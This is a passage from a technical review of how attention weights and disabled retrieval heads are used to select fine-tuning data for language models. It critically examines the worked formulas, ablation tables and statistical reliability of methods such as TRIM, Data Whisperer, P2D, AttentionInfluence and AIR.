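$$q_i = 1 - \frac{H_i}{\log n_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij} \log A_{ij}$$

Suppose a token can attend to four positions and gives them weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy is 0.59 and its maximum is log 4, or 1.39, so the saliency is about 0.58. If all four weights were 0.25, the entropy would reach its maximum and the saliency would be 0.

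Column saliency measures how much attention a token receives. It is the average weight that the token gets from all $m_j$ positions that can attend to it:

$$k_j = \frac{1}{m_j}\sum_i A_{ij}$$

If three positions can attend to a token and give it weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, its column saliency is 0.3. TRIM averages both values over all heads in the last six layers. It then rescales the column values within each text so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The final saliency $\alpha_i$ is the plain average of the row and column values.

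The rescaling step is sensitive to extreme values. In many language models, heads put a large weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is. Suppose the column values of four tokens are 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. Rescaling turns them into 1, 0.14, 0.05 and 0, so the column signal hardly distinguishes the tokens after the first.

Next, TRIM builds a "fingerprint" for each distinct token in the query set. For GSM8K, these tokens include "+", "half" and "Since". The fingerprint of token $t$ is a weighted average of its last-layer hidden states, scaled to length 1:

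$$f_t = \frac{\sum_{i \in O_t} \alpha_i \hat h_i}{\left\lVert \sum_{i \in O_t} \alpha_i \hat h_i \right\rVert}$$

Here $O_t$ is the set of places where $t$ occurs in the query set, and $\hat h_i$ is the hidden state at place $i$, also scaled to length 1. Suppose "half" occurs twice, with hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) and saliencies of 0.6 and 0.2. Its fingerprint is (0.95, 0.32), whereas equal weights would give (0.71, 0.71).

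To score a candidate, TRIM runs one forward pass and computes the cosine between each token's hidden state and that token's fingerprint. If "half" has the hidden state (0.8, 0.6) in the candidate, the cosine is 0.95. For a token that does not occur in the query set, TRIM uses the fingerprint of the token with the most similar input embedding, which is the vector that represents a token at the model's input, and multiplies the cosine by 0.9.

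The last step pools the token scores $s_j$ into one score for the candidate:

$$S(c) = 0.5\,\mathrm{mean}_j(s_j) + 0.5\,\max_j(s_j) + 0.05\,\kappa(c)$$

where $\kappa(c)$, called coverage, is the share of the candidate's tokens that received a score. Leaving coverage aside, a candidate with token scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 gets 0.65, while one with four scores of 0.6 gets 0.60. A single excellent match can thus outweigh a consistently good one. The candidates with the highest scores fill the budget.

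Nagaraj and colleagues present token-level scoring as a remedy for the bias toward short examples. The examples that TRIM selected for GSM8K averaged 446 tokens, compared with 323 for LESS. Part of this difference may come from a bias toward long examples, because a longer text has more chances to contain one very high token score.

### What attention contributes to TRIM

TRIM uses attention weights only for the query set, which has at most 285 examples in the main experiments. It uses only hidden states for the 270,000 candidates.

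Even within the query set, saliency affects only tokens that occur more than once. If a token occurs once, scaling its fingerprint to length 1 cancels the saliency weight and leaves the hidden state unchanged. With nine query examples for TyDiQA and ten for GSM8K, many tokens probably occur only once.

The same cancellation undermines an optional correction for common tokens. The correction multiplies the weight of each occurrence by a number that is larger for tokens that are rarer in the pool. This number is the same for every occurrence of a token, so it cancels out of the fingerprint unless it is zero. The correction barely changed accuracy on MMLU, which was 49.43 without it and 49.31 with it.

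The table shows MMLU scores for other variations. Each run fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a selected 5% of the pool. The default's score appears as 49.33 in some comparisons and 49.43 in others.

| Variation of TRIM | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default | 49.33 or 49.43 |
| Row saliency only | 47.43 |
| Column saliency only | 47.24 |
| Attention from the last 3 layers | 48.78 |
| Attention from the last 12 layers | 49.43 |
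| Pooling by mean only | 48.26 |
| Pooling by maximum only | 49.14 |
| No borrowed fingerprints | 44.79 |
| Scoring with the first warmup checkpoint | 46.37 |
| Scoring with the pretrained model | 44.26 |

Using only one kind of saliency lowers accuracy by about 2 points, so the choice of weights matters. But none of these runs weights all tokens equally, so they don't show how much attention adds in total. Accuracy falls more without borrowed fingerprints (4.6 points) or without a warmup (5.2 points), and both variants did worse than random selection, which scored 45.84. TRIM seems to depend mostly on hidden states from a model that has already trained on part of the pool.

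Small differences between these runs should be interpreted cautiously. Accuracy was 48.75 without the coverage term, 49.43 with coverage multiplied by 0.05, and 48.77 with coverage multiplied by 0.10. Nagaraj and colleagues intend the term only as a tie-breaker, and it is hard to see why it would add 0.7 points at a weight of 0.05 but hardly help at all at 0.10.

Nagaraj and colleagues also swapped answers between the GSM8K query examples, so that questions and answers no longer matched. With every answer swapped, TRIM's accuracy fell from 29.52 to 27.29. Random selection gave 18.21, so TRIM kept about four fifths of its gain over random selection. That part of the gain cannot depend on attention between a question and its own answer. It more likely reflects the vocabulary and style of worked arithmetic, which the swapped answers still contain.

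TRIM also needs few query examples. Five gave an accuracy of 27.37 on GSM8K, and beyond 20 the results levelled off at around 30.

### Data Whisperer: testing candidates as demonstrations

Data Whisperer relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from worked examples in its prompt, called demonstrations, without changing its parameters. It requires neither a warmup nor a separate query set.

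In each round, Wang and colleagues draw ten demonstrations and five other examples at random from the pool. They prompt the model with the demonstrations and their answers, followed by the other five questions without answers. They then score the model's answers against the correct ones, using exact match for GSM8K. For DialogSum (dialogues with summaries) and BioInstruct (biomedical instructions), they use ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. The answer score $s$ is the average over the five questions.

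All ten demonstrations receive the same answer score, so within a single prompt only attention separates them. The method takes one layer, adds up the attention that links each demonstration to the questions over all heads, and divides by the demonstration's length. For a demonstration $z$, the result is

$$\mathrm{score}(z) = s \cdot w_z, \qquad w_z = \frac{1}{|z|}\sum_h \sum_{i \in \text{questions}} \sum_{j \in z} A^{(h)}_{ij}$$

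In an example from the paper, the answer score is 0.78 and two demonstrations have attention weights of 0.11 and 0.26, which gives them scores of 0.086 and 0.203. If a candidate appears in several prompts, its final score is the average of its scores across those prompts. The method then selects the highest-scoring candidates until it reaches the budget.

The answer score is coarse because exact match on five questions allows only six values. It is also noisy, since a poor demonstration gets a high score if its prompt happens to contain easy questions or nine good demonstrations. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise.

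Wang and colleagues added the attention weights because the order of demonstrations can affect a model's answers, but it is not clear that the weights correct for this. Demonstrations near the questions may attract more attention simply because of their position, in which case the weights would add another order effect. Only averaging over many random orders would remove that effect.

### The argument that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning

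Data Whisperer assumes that a good demonstration is also a good training example. Wang and colleagues support this with an argument about a simplified form of attention.

Let $u$ be the vector that a head computes from the current token of a question to find relevant positions. Let the columns of $X_d$ be the hidden states of the demonstrations, and those of $X_q$ the hidden states of the question so far. The matrix $W_K$ produces the vectors that the head compares with $u$, and $W_V$ produces the vectors that it mixes. Real attention applies a softmax to the comparisons. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and the scaling factor, so the output splits into a sum:

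$$W_V X_q (W_K X_q)^\top u + W_V X_d (W_K X_d)^\top u = (W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,u$$

Here $W_0 = W_V X_q (W_K X_q)^\top$ is the matrix the head would apply without demonstrations, and $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ is everything the demonstrations add. Fine-tuning instead changes $W_K$ and $W_V$ themselves. If the prompt contains only the question, the same simplification gives an output of the form $(W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{FT}})\,u$. Wang and colleagues infer from this shared structure that selection by in-context learning is valid for fine-tuning.

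The first problem is that Data Whisperer uses models with softmax attention, where the neat separation into $W_0$ and an update does not hold. Suppose a head gives all its weight to one earlier token of the question, and the prompt then gains one demonstration token that matches $u$ equally well. The softmax gives each token a weight of 0.5, which halves the question's contribution. In linear attention, the question's contribution would stay the same and the demonstration's would be added to it.

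Even with linear attention, the argument shows only that both changes have the same form, not that they are similar. If $W_0$ were the single number 1, demonstrations might add 0.5 while fine-tuning subtracted 0.5, and both would fit the formula. The fine-tuning update also depends on the loss, the optimizer and all the other training examples, none of which appear in $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$. The derivation is better read as motivation for the method, and evidence that the method works has to come from its results.

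The selected examples suggest one way the two uses might agree. With a budget of 1%, Data Whisperer chose examples with lower perplexity than the pool as a whole on all three datasets. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that easy examples are best when the budget is very small. Simply choosing low-perplexity examples might therefore select some of the same ones, but their experiments do not include that baseline.

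### How much attention adds to Data Whisperer

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of the answer score from that of the attention weights in an experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. They ran the method without attention, then with attention from layer 5, 13 or 30. The table shows the result of random selection, the points that the answer score alone adds to it, and the further change from also using attention from each layer.

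| Dataset | Budget | Random | Gain from answer score | Change with layer 5 | Change with layer 13 | Change with layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1% | 56.95 | +3.61 | +0.17 | +0.40 | +1.74 |
| | 5% | 64.71 | +3.74 | +0.53 | +1.20 | +0.26 |
| | 10% | 69.66 | +2.06 | −0.47 | +0.74 | +0.07 |
| DialogSum | 1% | 31.66 | +2.69 | +3.62 | +2.12 | +3.70 |
| | 5% | 39.88 | +0.41 | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.21 |
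| | 10% | 41.45 | +0.46 | +0.03 | +0.27 | −0.11 |
| BioInstruct | 1% | 28.38 | +2.13 | −1.24 | +1.73 | −1.07 |
| | 5% | 34.61 | +1.77 | −0.02 | +0.89 | −0.06 |
| | 10% | 38.70 | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.37 | −0.04 |

On GSM8K with a budget of 5%, random selection gives an accuracy of 64.71, the answer score alone gives 68.45, and adding attention from layer 13 raises that to 69.65. Across all nine comparisons, the answer score adds an average of 1.9 points and attention adds another 0.9. Most of the gain therefore comes from the model's output, although attention adds more than the answer score on DialogSum at 5% and BioInstruct at 10%.

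The benefit of attention also depends on the layer. Using layer 13 beat the version without attention in all nine comparisons, but layer 5 did worse than that version in four and layer 30 in five. Adding attention from a badly chosen layer could therefore reduce accuracy. The main results also use different layers for different cases. The figure for 1% of DialogSum comes from layer 30, and the figure for 5% comes from layer 13. Choosing the best layer for each case may have made the method look somewhat better than it would be on a new task.

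The number of examples in the prompt can matter more than the attention weights. For 5% of GSM8K, ten demonstrations with five questions gave a score of 69.65, while fifteen demonstrations with ten questions gave 66.56. The 3.1-point difference is more than twice the gain from the attention weights in the same setting.

### P2D: counting attention only in task-sensitive heads

Data Whisperer adds up attention over every head in a layer, although many of those heads may have little to do with the task. P2D, the method introduced in *From Parameters to Data* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), keeps Data Whisperer's prompts and answer scores but counts attention only in heads that appear sensitive to the task. After selecting the data, it trains only those heads and freezes the rest of the model.

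To find the heads, Chen and colleagues first train a copy of the model, called a proxy, for 20 steps on 100 random examples. They then check which heads changed most. For each head $h$ they multiply its matrices together as $W_Q W_K^\top W_V$, both before and after the short run, and convert the entries of each product into a probability distribution with a softmax. The sensitivity score is the distance between the two distributions:

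$$s_h = W_1\left(P^h_{\text{before}},\, P^h_{\text{after}}\right)$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. P2D selects the top 10% of heads, or 79 of 784 in Qwen-2.5-7B, using only the model's parameters. It then uses attention weights to compute the same kind of product as Data Whisperer, but sums over only the selected heads $h$, which lie in several layers.

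The proxy itself performs poorly, with an accuracy of 18.5 on GSM8K compared with an average of 58.9 for the three original models. But Chen and colleagues argue that the ranking of heads stabilizes long before accuracy does. They found that proxies trained on different random draws of 100 examples shared about 91% of their top heads. The final selections also overlapped by about 93% between runs that used different random demonstrations, so the noise in individual prompts seems to average out.

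The paper also reports that using a 50-step proxy changes scores little, but it gives two sets of results. In one, GSM8K accuracy rises from 78.82 to 78.85 and the DialogSum score rises from 44.04 to 44.08. In the other, GSM8K accuracy rises to 79.37 and the DialogSum score falls to 42.18.

The full method depends heavily on how heads are ranked. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Wasserstein distance with cosine similarity, the average over the three datasets dropped from 51.9 to 37.7. But this changed both the data selected and the heads trained, so the result does not show which of the two choices got worse. A cleaner test of the selection step would count attention in a random 10% of heads and then train all parameters on the selected data.

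### Separating P2D's data from its training method

P2D's main result is a gain of 8.3 points over a strong baseline that selects data with Nuggets and then trains all parameters. Nuggets scores an example by how much it helps as a single demonstration. Because the full P2D method both selects different data and trains fewer heads, the gain combines the effects of the two changes.

The table shows the main results, averaged over three datasets (GSM8K, DialogSum and BioInstruct) and three models (Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct). Each selection method used 10% of the data.

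| Training data | All parameters trained | Only P2D's heads trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuggets 10% | 43.54 | 43.30 | −0.24 |
| IFD 10% | 44.06 | 43.77 | −0.29 |
| Data Whisperer 10% | 48.67 | 49.38 | +0.71 |
| P2D 10% | 50.58 | 51.87 | +1.29 |
| Full dataset | 54.70 | 56.22 | +1.52 |

With all parameters trained, P2D's data beats Data Whisperer's by 1.9 points, which is the best available estimate of how much restricting attention to chosen heads improves selection. Training only those heads then adds 1.3 points. Most of the 8.3 points comes from the weak data that Nuggets selected.

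That baseline did worse than random selection. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only P2D's heads on a random 10% of the data and got an average of 46.9, which is 3.6 points above Nuggets and 3.1 above IFD with the same heads trained. Data Whisperer beat random selection by 2.5 points, and P2D beat it by 5.0. The paper labels this experiment as a test on Qwen-2.5-7B, but the figures that also appear in the main results are averages over the three models.

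Chen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their results. According to their "Strong Map Hypothesis", a small set of heads dominates adaptation to a task and acts as a key to particular patterns in the data. They describe the selected examples and the chosen heads as each necessary for the other. Training only the chosen heads helped more on P2D's data than on the other 10% subsets, but it helped most on the full dataset, which P2D did not select. If the examples and heads depended on each other as described, it should have helped most on P2D's data.

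The paper's other evidence is that training randomly chosen heads on P2D's data lowers the average score to 43.9, compared with 50.6 for training all parameters. But training random heads on the full dataset also lowers the score by 8.1 points. The drop therefore shows that training a random 10% of heads works poorly whatever the data, and isn't evidence of a special match between data and heads.

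The advantage of P2D's data holds across model sizes. Averaged over the three datasets, with all parameters trained, P2D's data beat Data Whisperer's by about 1.1 points on the 1.5-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, by 1.6 points at 7 and 14 billion, and by 2.1 points at 32 billion.

Across the three main models, the complete P2D method, using 10% of the data, scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning on all the data for GSM8K (78.8 against 78.4), but lower on DialogSum (44.0 against 46.5) and clearly lower on BioInstruct (32.7 against 39.3). Chen and colleagues write that the method surpasses full fine-tuning on all three tasks at 14 billion parameters, but their figures show this only for GSM8K. At 32 billion parameters it does surpass full fine-tuning on all three, though training the same heads on the full dataset gave better results still.

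### Long-range attention in long documents

Attention has a more direct use in selecting long documents, because one aim of training on them is to teach a model to use distant context. Two methods from 2025, LADM and LongAttn, use attention to score long documents. LADM, as Nagaraj and colleagues describe it, measures long-range dependencies from attention scores. LongAttn considers both how strong the long-range attention is and how evenly it is spread across the document's tokens.

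Long-range attention might distinguish between texts of the same length. Suppose one text of 32,000 tokens joins together dozens of unrelated news items, and another is part of a novel. The opening words of the news text rarely help to predict its last ones. In the novel, a name or a promise from the opening may matter many pages later, and some attention heads will give it weight.

LADM and LongAttn select data for continued pretraining, in which a model keeps learning to predict the next token of raw text. Because they don't select instruction-response pairs, their success is only weak evidence that attention can guide the choice of fine-tuning data. Typical fine-tuning examples are also too short for much long-range attention. In the datasets that Chen and colleagues used, examples averaged about 160 tokens in GSM8K and 94 in BioInstruct.

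## Scoring examples by switching off attention heads

Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not whether the model's predictions depend on that information. A more direct test is to disable some heads and measure how much worse the model predicts a text. AttentionInfluence and AIR both disable retrieval heads and give priority to the examples on which the loss rises most.

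### How to find retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found these heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They insert a short sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and ask a question that only the needle answers. While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if two conditions hold:

1. The token that the model generates occurs in the needle.
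2. The position with the head's largest attention weight lies in the needle and holds that same token.

The retrieval score of head $h$ is the share of the needle that it copies:

$$R_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that the head copies. If the needle has ten tokens and the head copies nine, the score is 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens with the needle at different depths. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero. Only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for calling a head a retrieval head.

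Hua and colleagues and Liu and colleagues instead take the top-scoring 5% of heads, which is 39 of 784 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIR's scoring model. This rule always selects the same number of heads, regardless of how many actually copy. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses a threshold.

Both teams also relax the second condition, allowing the position to be anywhere in the visible text. A head that attends to some other "the" can then get credit for copying "the" from the needle. For their test, Hua and colleagues wrote 800 prompts with a list of random 32-character keys in each prompt, and paired every key with a sentence from a web page. The model has to return the sentence for a given key, which it can only do by copying.

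*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a strict copying criterion can miss heads that retrieve meaning instead of exact words. For example, a step that turns "twice as many" into "2x" depends on the earlier text but copies nothing from it.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues gives a reason to use these heads to choose reasoning data. They disabled retrieval heads in a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested it on MMLU, GSM8K and a set of multi-step questions. Accuracy fell clearly when the model wrote out its reasoning, but hardly changed when it gave only an answer. Written reasoning keeps referring back to the question and to earlier steps, and the model could not retrieve these reliably without the heads.

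### From disabled heads to a score

Disabling a head makes its attention weights equal. The head still adds a vector to the hidden state, but that vector is now a plain average over the text, with no extra weight on the token to copy. The model's parameters stay the same.

Both methods score an example by the rise in its loss divided by the loss with the heads intact. Suppose the total loss of one example rises from 50 to 60 and that of another from 10 to 13. The scores are 10/50 = 0.2 and 3/10 = 0.3, so the second example ranks higher even though its loss rises by less. Hua and colleagues average the loss over tokens and Liu and colleagues add it up, but the score is the same because the number of tokens cancels in the division.

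Dividing by the intact loss keeps long or difficult examples from dominating the ranking. It also favors text that the intact model already predicts well, because a small denominator makes any rise look large. Typical losses differ between code, mathematics and prose, so both methods compare scores only within a domain.

### AttentionInfluence: the test on pretraining data

AttentionInfluence selects pretraining data, so its results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter model to score the SmolLM corpus, which contains 241 billion tokens of educational web pages, synthetic textbooks, code and mathematics. The top-scoring 20% of documents contained 73.1 billion tokens, or 30% of the corpus, so they were about 1.5 times as long as the average document.

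They then trained two seven-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens each. The baseline used the corpus alone. The other model used the corpus plus a second copy of the selected documents, so it trained on each selected document about six times and on every other document about three times. The experiment therefore tests giving the selected documents more weight rather than training on them alone.

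The average score across all benchmarks rose from 44.51 to 45.26. The gap was larger (40.09 against 41.34) before the final training phase, in which the learning rate falls. The gains were mostly in knowledge, mathematics and code, while scores on some everyday reasoning tests fell.

Disabling 5% of a model's heads makes any text harder to predict, so a control is needed to show that the effect is specific to retrieval heads. Hua and colleagues disabled the same number of other heads, chosen at random, in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The table shows the results of this control beside how the selected data changed the larger model's scores. HumanEval tests writing short programs, DROP tests reading passages that involve numbers, and WinoGrande tests common sense.

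| Benchmark | Intact | Random other heads disabled | Retrieval heads disabled | Change in the 7B model from selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18.2 | 12.7 | 0.7 | +2.7 |
| BBH | 31.7 | 30.1 | 4.3 | +0.9 |
| MMLU | 42.6 | 41.7 | 30.9 | +1.4 |
| DROP | 23.4 | 21.9 | 11.4 | +0.4 |
| HumanEval | 17.1 | 11.6 | 11.0 | +3.5 |
| WinoGrande | 60.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 | −2.2 |

On most of these tests, disabling retrieval heads lowers scores far more than disabling random heads. Hua and colleagues also report a "mirror effect", in which the selected data tends to help on the tasks that suffer most when retrieval heads are off. The match is loose, though. BBH had one of the largest drops but gained only 0.9 points from the selected data, while HumanEval gained the most even though disabling retrieval heads hurt it barely more than disabling random ones.

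The control shows that retrieval heads matter for benchmark accuracy, but not that scoring documents with them yields better training data than scoring with other heads would. Testing that would require scoring the corpus with random heads disabled and training a model on the documents selected by that score.

*CircuitSeer* (2025) reports a comparison of this kind for fine-tuning data. It disables heads one at a time, keeps the 5% whose removal most increases the model's loss on difficult mathematics problems, and scores examples by the attention in those heads. Data chosen with these heads gave an average accuracy of 64.5, against 61.2 for data chosen with random heads. But the results for random heads are identical to those for randomly chosen data on all nine benchmarks, although the paper describes random heads as marginally better. One set of figures may have been copied from the other,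 so the control can't be relied on.

### AIR: choosing 1,000 reasoning traces

AIR applies the same sample score to fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues posted it in December 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Its candidate pool comes from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and used a Gemini model to write a reasoning trace and an answer for each.

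Muennighoff and colleagues also made their own selection of 1,000 examples, called s1K, which is AIR's main point of comparison. They removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then sampled from the remaining examples across subject areas, favoring longer traces, and took 384 examples directly from sources they considered high-quality.

Liu and colleagues scored the pool with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, selected 1,000 examples and fine-tuned the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. They chose the top-scoring examples within each category, such as mathematics or science, and kept the categories in the same proportions as in s1K, so the automatic method reuses part of s1K's curated design.

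The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 (30 questions from a mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions).

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 59,000 | 53.30 | 92.80 | 58.10 | 68.07 |
| Curated s1K | 50.00 | 92.60 | 56.60 | 66.40 |
| AIR 1,000 | 50.00 | 90.80 | 55.00 | 65.27 |
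| Longest 1,000 | 33.30 | 90.40 | 59.60 | 61.10 |
| Random 1,000 | 36.70 | 90.60 | 52.00 | 59.77 |
| Diverse 1,000 | 26.70 | 91.20 | 54.60 | 57.50 |
| Random by type 1,000 | 30.00 | 90.40 | 51.01 | 57.14 |

AIR beats random selection by 5.5 points and comes within 1.1 points of the curated set, but training on everything still works best.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the questions AIR had selected but replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Averaged over the same three benchmarks and AIME 2025, AIR scored 67.14, random selection 60.02 and the curated questions 65.43. They write that AIR outperformed the curated set on all four benchmarks, but the two tied on both AIME tests. Nearly all of AIR's lead over the curated set comes from GPQA Diamond, where the model trained on AIR's selection answered 12 more questions correctly.

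In this experiment, AIR computed the score on the Gemini traces, but the final model was not trained on them. If the gain is real, the score must partly reflect the quality of the questions, not just the quality of the reasoning text.

### AIR: weighting steps within a trace

AIR can also keep all the examples and change how much each reasoning step counts in training. It splits a trace into steps, usually at line breaks, and gives step $k$, with tokens $s_k$, the average rise in loss per token:

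$$S_k = \frac{1}{|s_k|}\sum_{t \in s_k}\left[\ell_{\text{disabled}}(t) - \ell_{\text{intact}}(t)\right]$$

Unlike the sample score, this is an absolute rise, without division by the intact loss. The 20% of steps with the highest scores get a raw weight $\tilde w_k$ of 2 and the others get 1. AIR then rescales the weights so that they add up to the number of response tokens $N$:

$$w_k = \tilde w_k \cdot \frac{N}{\sum_j |s_j|\,\tilde w_j}$$

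Suppose a response has 100 tokens, 20 of them in high-scoring steps. With a raw weight of 2 for those tokens and 1 for the rest, the weights add up to 20 × 2 + 80 × 1 = 120. Scaling the total back to 100 gives each token in a high-scoring step a weight of 2 × 100/120, or 1.67, and every other token 0.83. Each token in a high-scoring step still counts twice as much as any other token, but the total weight of the example does not change.

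Liu and colleagues tested this on the 1,000 curated questions with DeepSeek-R1 traces. In one comparison, they doubled the weight of random steps. In another, they chose the steps with the highest entropy, where the model was least certain of the next token.

| Steps with double weight | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.70 | 94.40 | 60.60 | 70.57 |
| Random 20% | 56.67 | 94.00 | 61.62 | 70.76 |
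| Highest-entropy 20% | 63.33 | 93.80 | 64.14 | 73.76 |
| AIR's top 20% | 66.67 | 95.60 | 65.66 | 75.98 |

Selecting steps with AIR gains 5.2 points over selecting them at random. Selecting by entropy, which needs only output probabilities, gains 3.0 points, so disabling heads accounts for at most 2.2 points of AIR's gain.

### How reliable the AIR results are

In the selection experiment, AIR's model solved 15 of the 30 AIME questions and the model trained on randomly selected data solved 11, a gap of 13.3 points. Those four questions account for about four fifths of AIR's lead in the average score. The rest comes from one more correct answer on MATH500 and six more on GPQA Diamond. If each question is an independent draw, a score near 50% on 30 questions has a standard error of about 9 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 13 points. Chance could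 therefore easily have produced the AIME gap.

In the step-weighting experiment, AIR beats entropy by one question on AIME, nine on MATH500 and three on GPQA. The settings also favor AIR. Liu and colleagues tried several shares of steps and several weights on these same benchmarks, then reported the best combination. The entropy and random versions used the 20% share that had worked best for AIR.

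Repeated runs would show how much of this is noise, but the paper reports none in its main text or appendices. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine reasoning models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 ranged from 41.7 to 61.7 depending on the seed.

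Those figures come from models that choose each token partly at random. Liu and colleagues always take the most probable token, which removes that source of variation. Even then, larger models can give different outputs, according to *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025). Hochlehnert and colleagues saw one model's AIME 2024 accuracy vary by up to 8 points between computing clusters. This affects the comparison with s1K, since AIR's figures for that set are identical to the ones Muennighoff and colleagues published earlier from their own training run on other hardware.

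Training adds more variation, because the order of the examples can change the final model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing the training seed of one 35-billion-parameter model affected accuracy more than any of the data or training changes it tested. A single fine-tuning run per method is therefore weak evidence for differences of a few points.

AIR's lead also depends on which random baseline it is compared with. Liu and colleagues' headline comparison, which includes AIME 2025, gives AIR a lead of 6.9 points over "random" selection with Gemini traces. That baseline is random selection by type, the weaker of the two. On the three benchmarks for which both baselines have results, AIR leads random selection by type by 8.1 points and plain random selection by only 5.5. Selection by type may be the closer match if it uses the same category proportions as AIR,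 but the headline comparison does not show that plain random selection did better.

### Useful to learn from, or only self-referential?

A high score shows that the scoring model relies on copying to predict a text. Hua et al. and Liu et al. interpret this as a sign of intensive reasoning. Their interpretation is plausible because written reasoning depends heavily on these heads, but repetition alone can also raise the score.

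Suppose two traces have 100 tokens each. Each new token has a loss of 0.5 whether or not the heads are disabled, while each copied token has a loss of 0.05 with the heads intact and 1.0 with them disabled. If a trace has 5 copied tokens, disabling the heads raises its total loss from 47.75 to 52.5, a relative increase of 0.10, which is its score. If it has 20, the total rises from 41 to 60 and the score is 0.46. The score can't distinguish a careful proof that keeps returning to its premises from a form letter that repeats the customer's name and address, since either could be the second trace.

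The model also has the least to learn from the copied tokens. A loss of 0.05 means the model already gives the right token a probability of about 0.95, so its output error, and therefore the gradient, is usually small. An influence score would give such a token little weight, while AIR treats it as important. AIR's experiments don't include a gradient-based method, so they can't show which approach is right.

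There is some evidence that the score detects more than repetition. Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether sampled documents contained chains of reasoning, comparing AttentionInfluence's selections with those of a classifier for educational value. In mathematics, 88% of AttentionInfluence's documents contained such chains, against 52% of the classifier's. In code, the figures were 87% and 76%. AttentionInfluence did slightly worse than the classifier in the other two parts of the corpus, which hold more than 90% of the tokens. Its mathematics and code documents were also about twice as long as the classifier's, and longer documents have more room for both reasoning and repetition.

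Length alone does not seem to explain AIR's result, since training on the longest 1,000 traces gave an average score 4.2 points lower. AIR's lead again depends on AIME, where the difference was five questions. Training on the longest traces gave a better score on GPQA Diamond.

Liu and colleagues describe the steps with high scores as turning points and self-corrections. In one of their examples, the model rechecks its answer by testing the argument on a smaller number and confirms the result, which is a habit worth teaching. But in another example, the question calls for a calculation based on "the previous part of the question", which is missing. The model keeps returning to the missing part, restating the same formula and guessing at numbers. AIR still doubles the weight of a fifth of the steps in this trace, because the step ranking cannot reject a bad trace.

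To separate the two explanations, researchers could match examples for length and for the share of tokens that repeat earlier text, then train one model on the high-scoring examples and another on the low-scoring ones. If the high-scoring examples no longer had an advantage, a simple count of repeated words could replace scoring by switching off heads.

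## Turning scores into a training set

Influence scores and hidden-state similarities usually form a table with one score for each pair of query and candidate. A selection rule then uses the table to choose a single subset of the candidates. With the same scores, the choice of rule can change accuracy by several points.

### How the main rules work

Suppose there are two queries, four candidates and a budget of two.

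| Candidate | Score for query 1 | Score for query 2 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 |

**Top k by mean** selects D and A. It favors candidates that help with many queries, so it leaves out C, the best candidate for query 2.

**Top k by maximum** ranks each candidate by its best score on any query. It selects A and B, which both help with query 1 but provide almost no help with query 2.

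**Greedy round-robin**, which Ivison and colleagues used, goes through the queries in turn. It picks the best candidate for query 1 (A), removes it from the pool, then picks the best remaining candidate for query 2 (C). It repeats this cycle until the budget is full.

**Nearest-neighbor rules** come from *TSDS* (2024). For each query, the uniform version divides one unit of mass equally among the K closest candidates. It then adds up each candidate's mass over all queries and selects the candidates with the highest totals. With K = 1, it selects A and C, as round-robin does. With K = 3, the closest candidates are A, B and D for query 1 and C, D and A for query 2, so it selects A and D.

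A second version, KNN-KDE, gives less mass to candidates in crowded regions. Suppose a query's four nearest neighbors are three copies of one example and one different example. The uniform version gives each a quarter of the mass. If the density estimate is three times as high for the copies, KNN-KDE gives each copy a sixth and the different example a half. Copies still receive equal mass, so a cut-off by mass usually keeps all of them or none.

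**Unbalanced optimal transport** (UOT) is a rule that Nayak and colleagues propose. Optimal transport looks for the cheapest way to move mass from the queries to the candidates, where moving mass further costs more. The ordinary version fixes how much mass each candidate must receive, including irrelevant ones. The unbalanced version only penalizes departures from those amounts:

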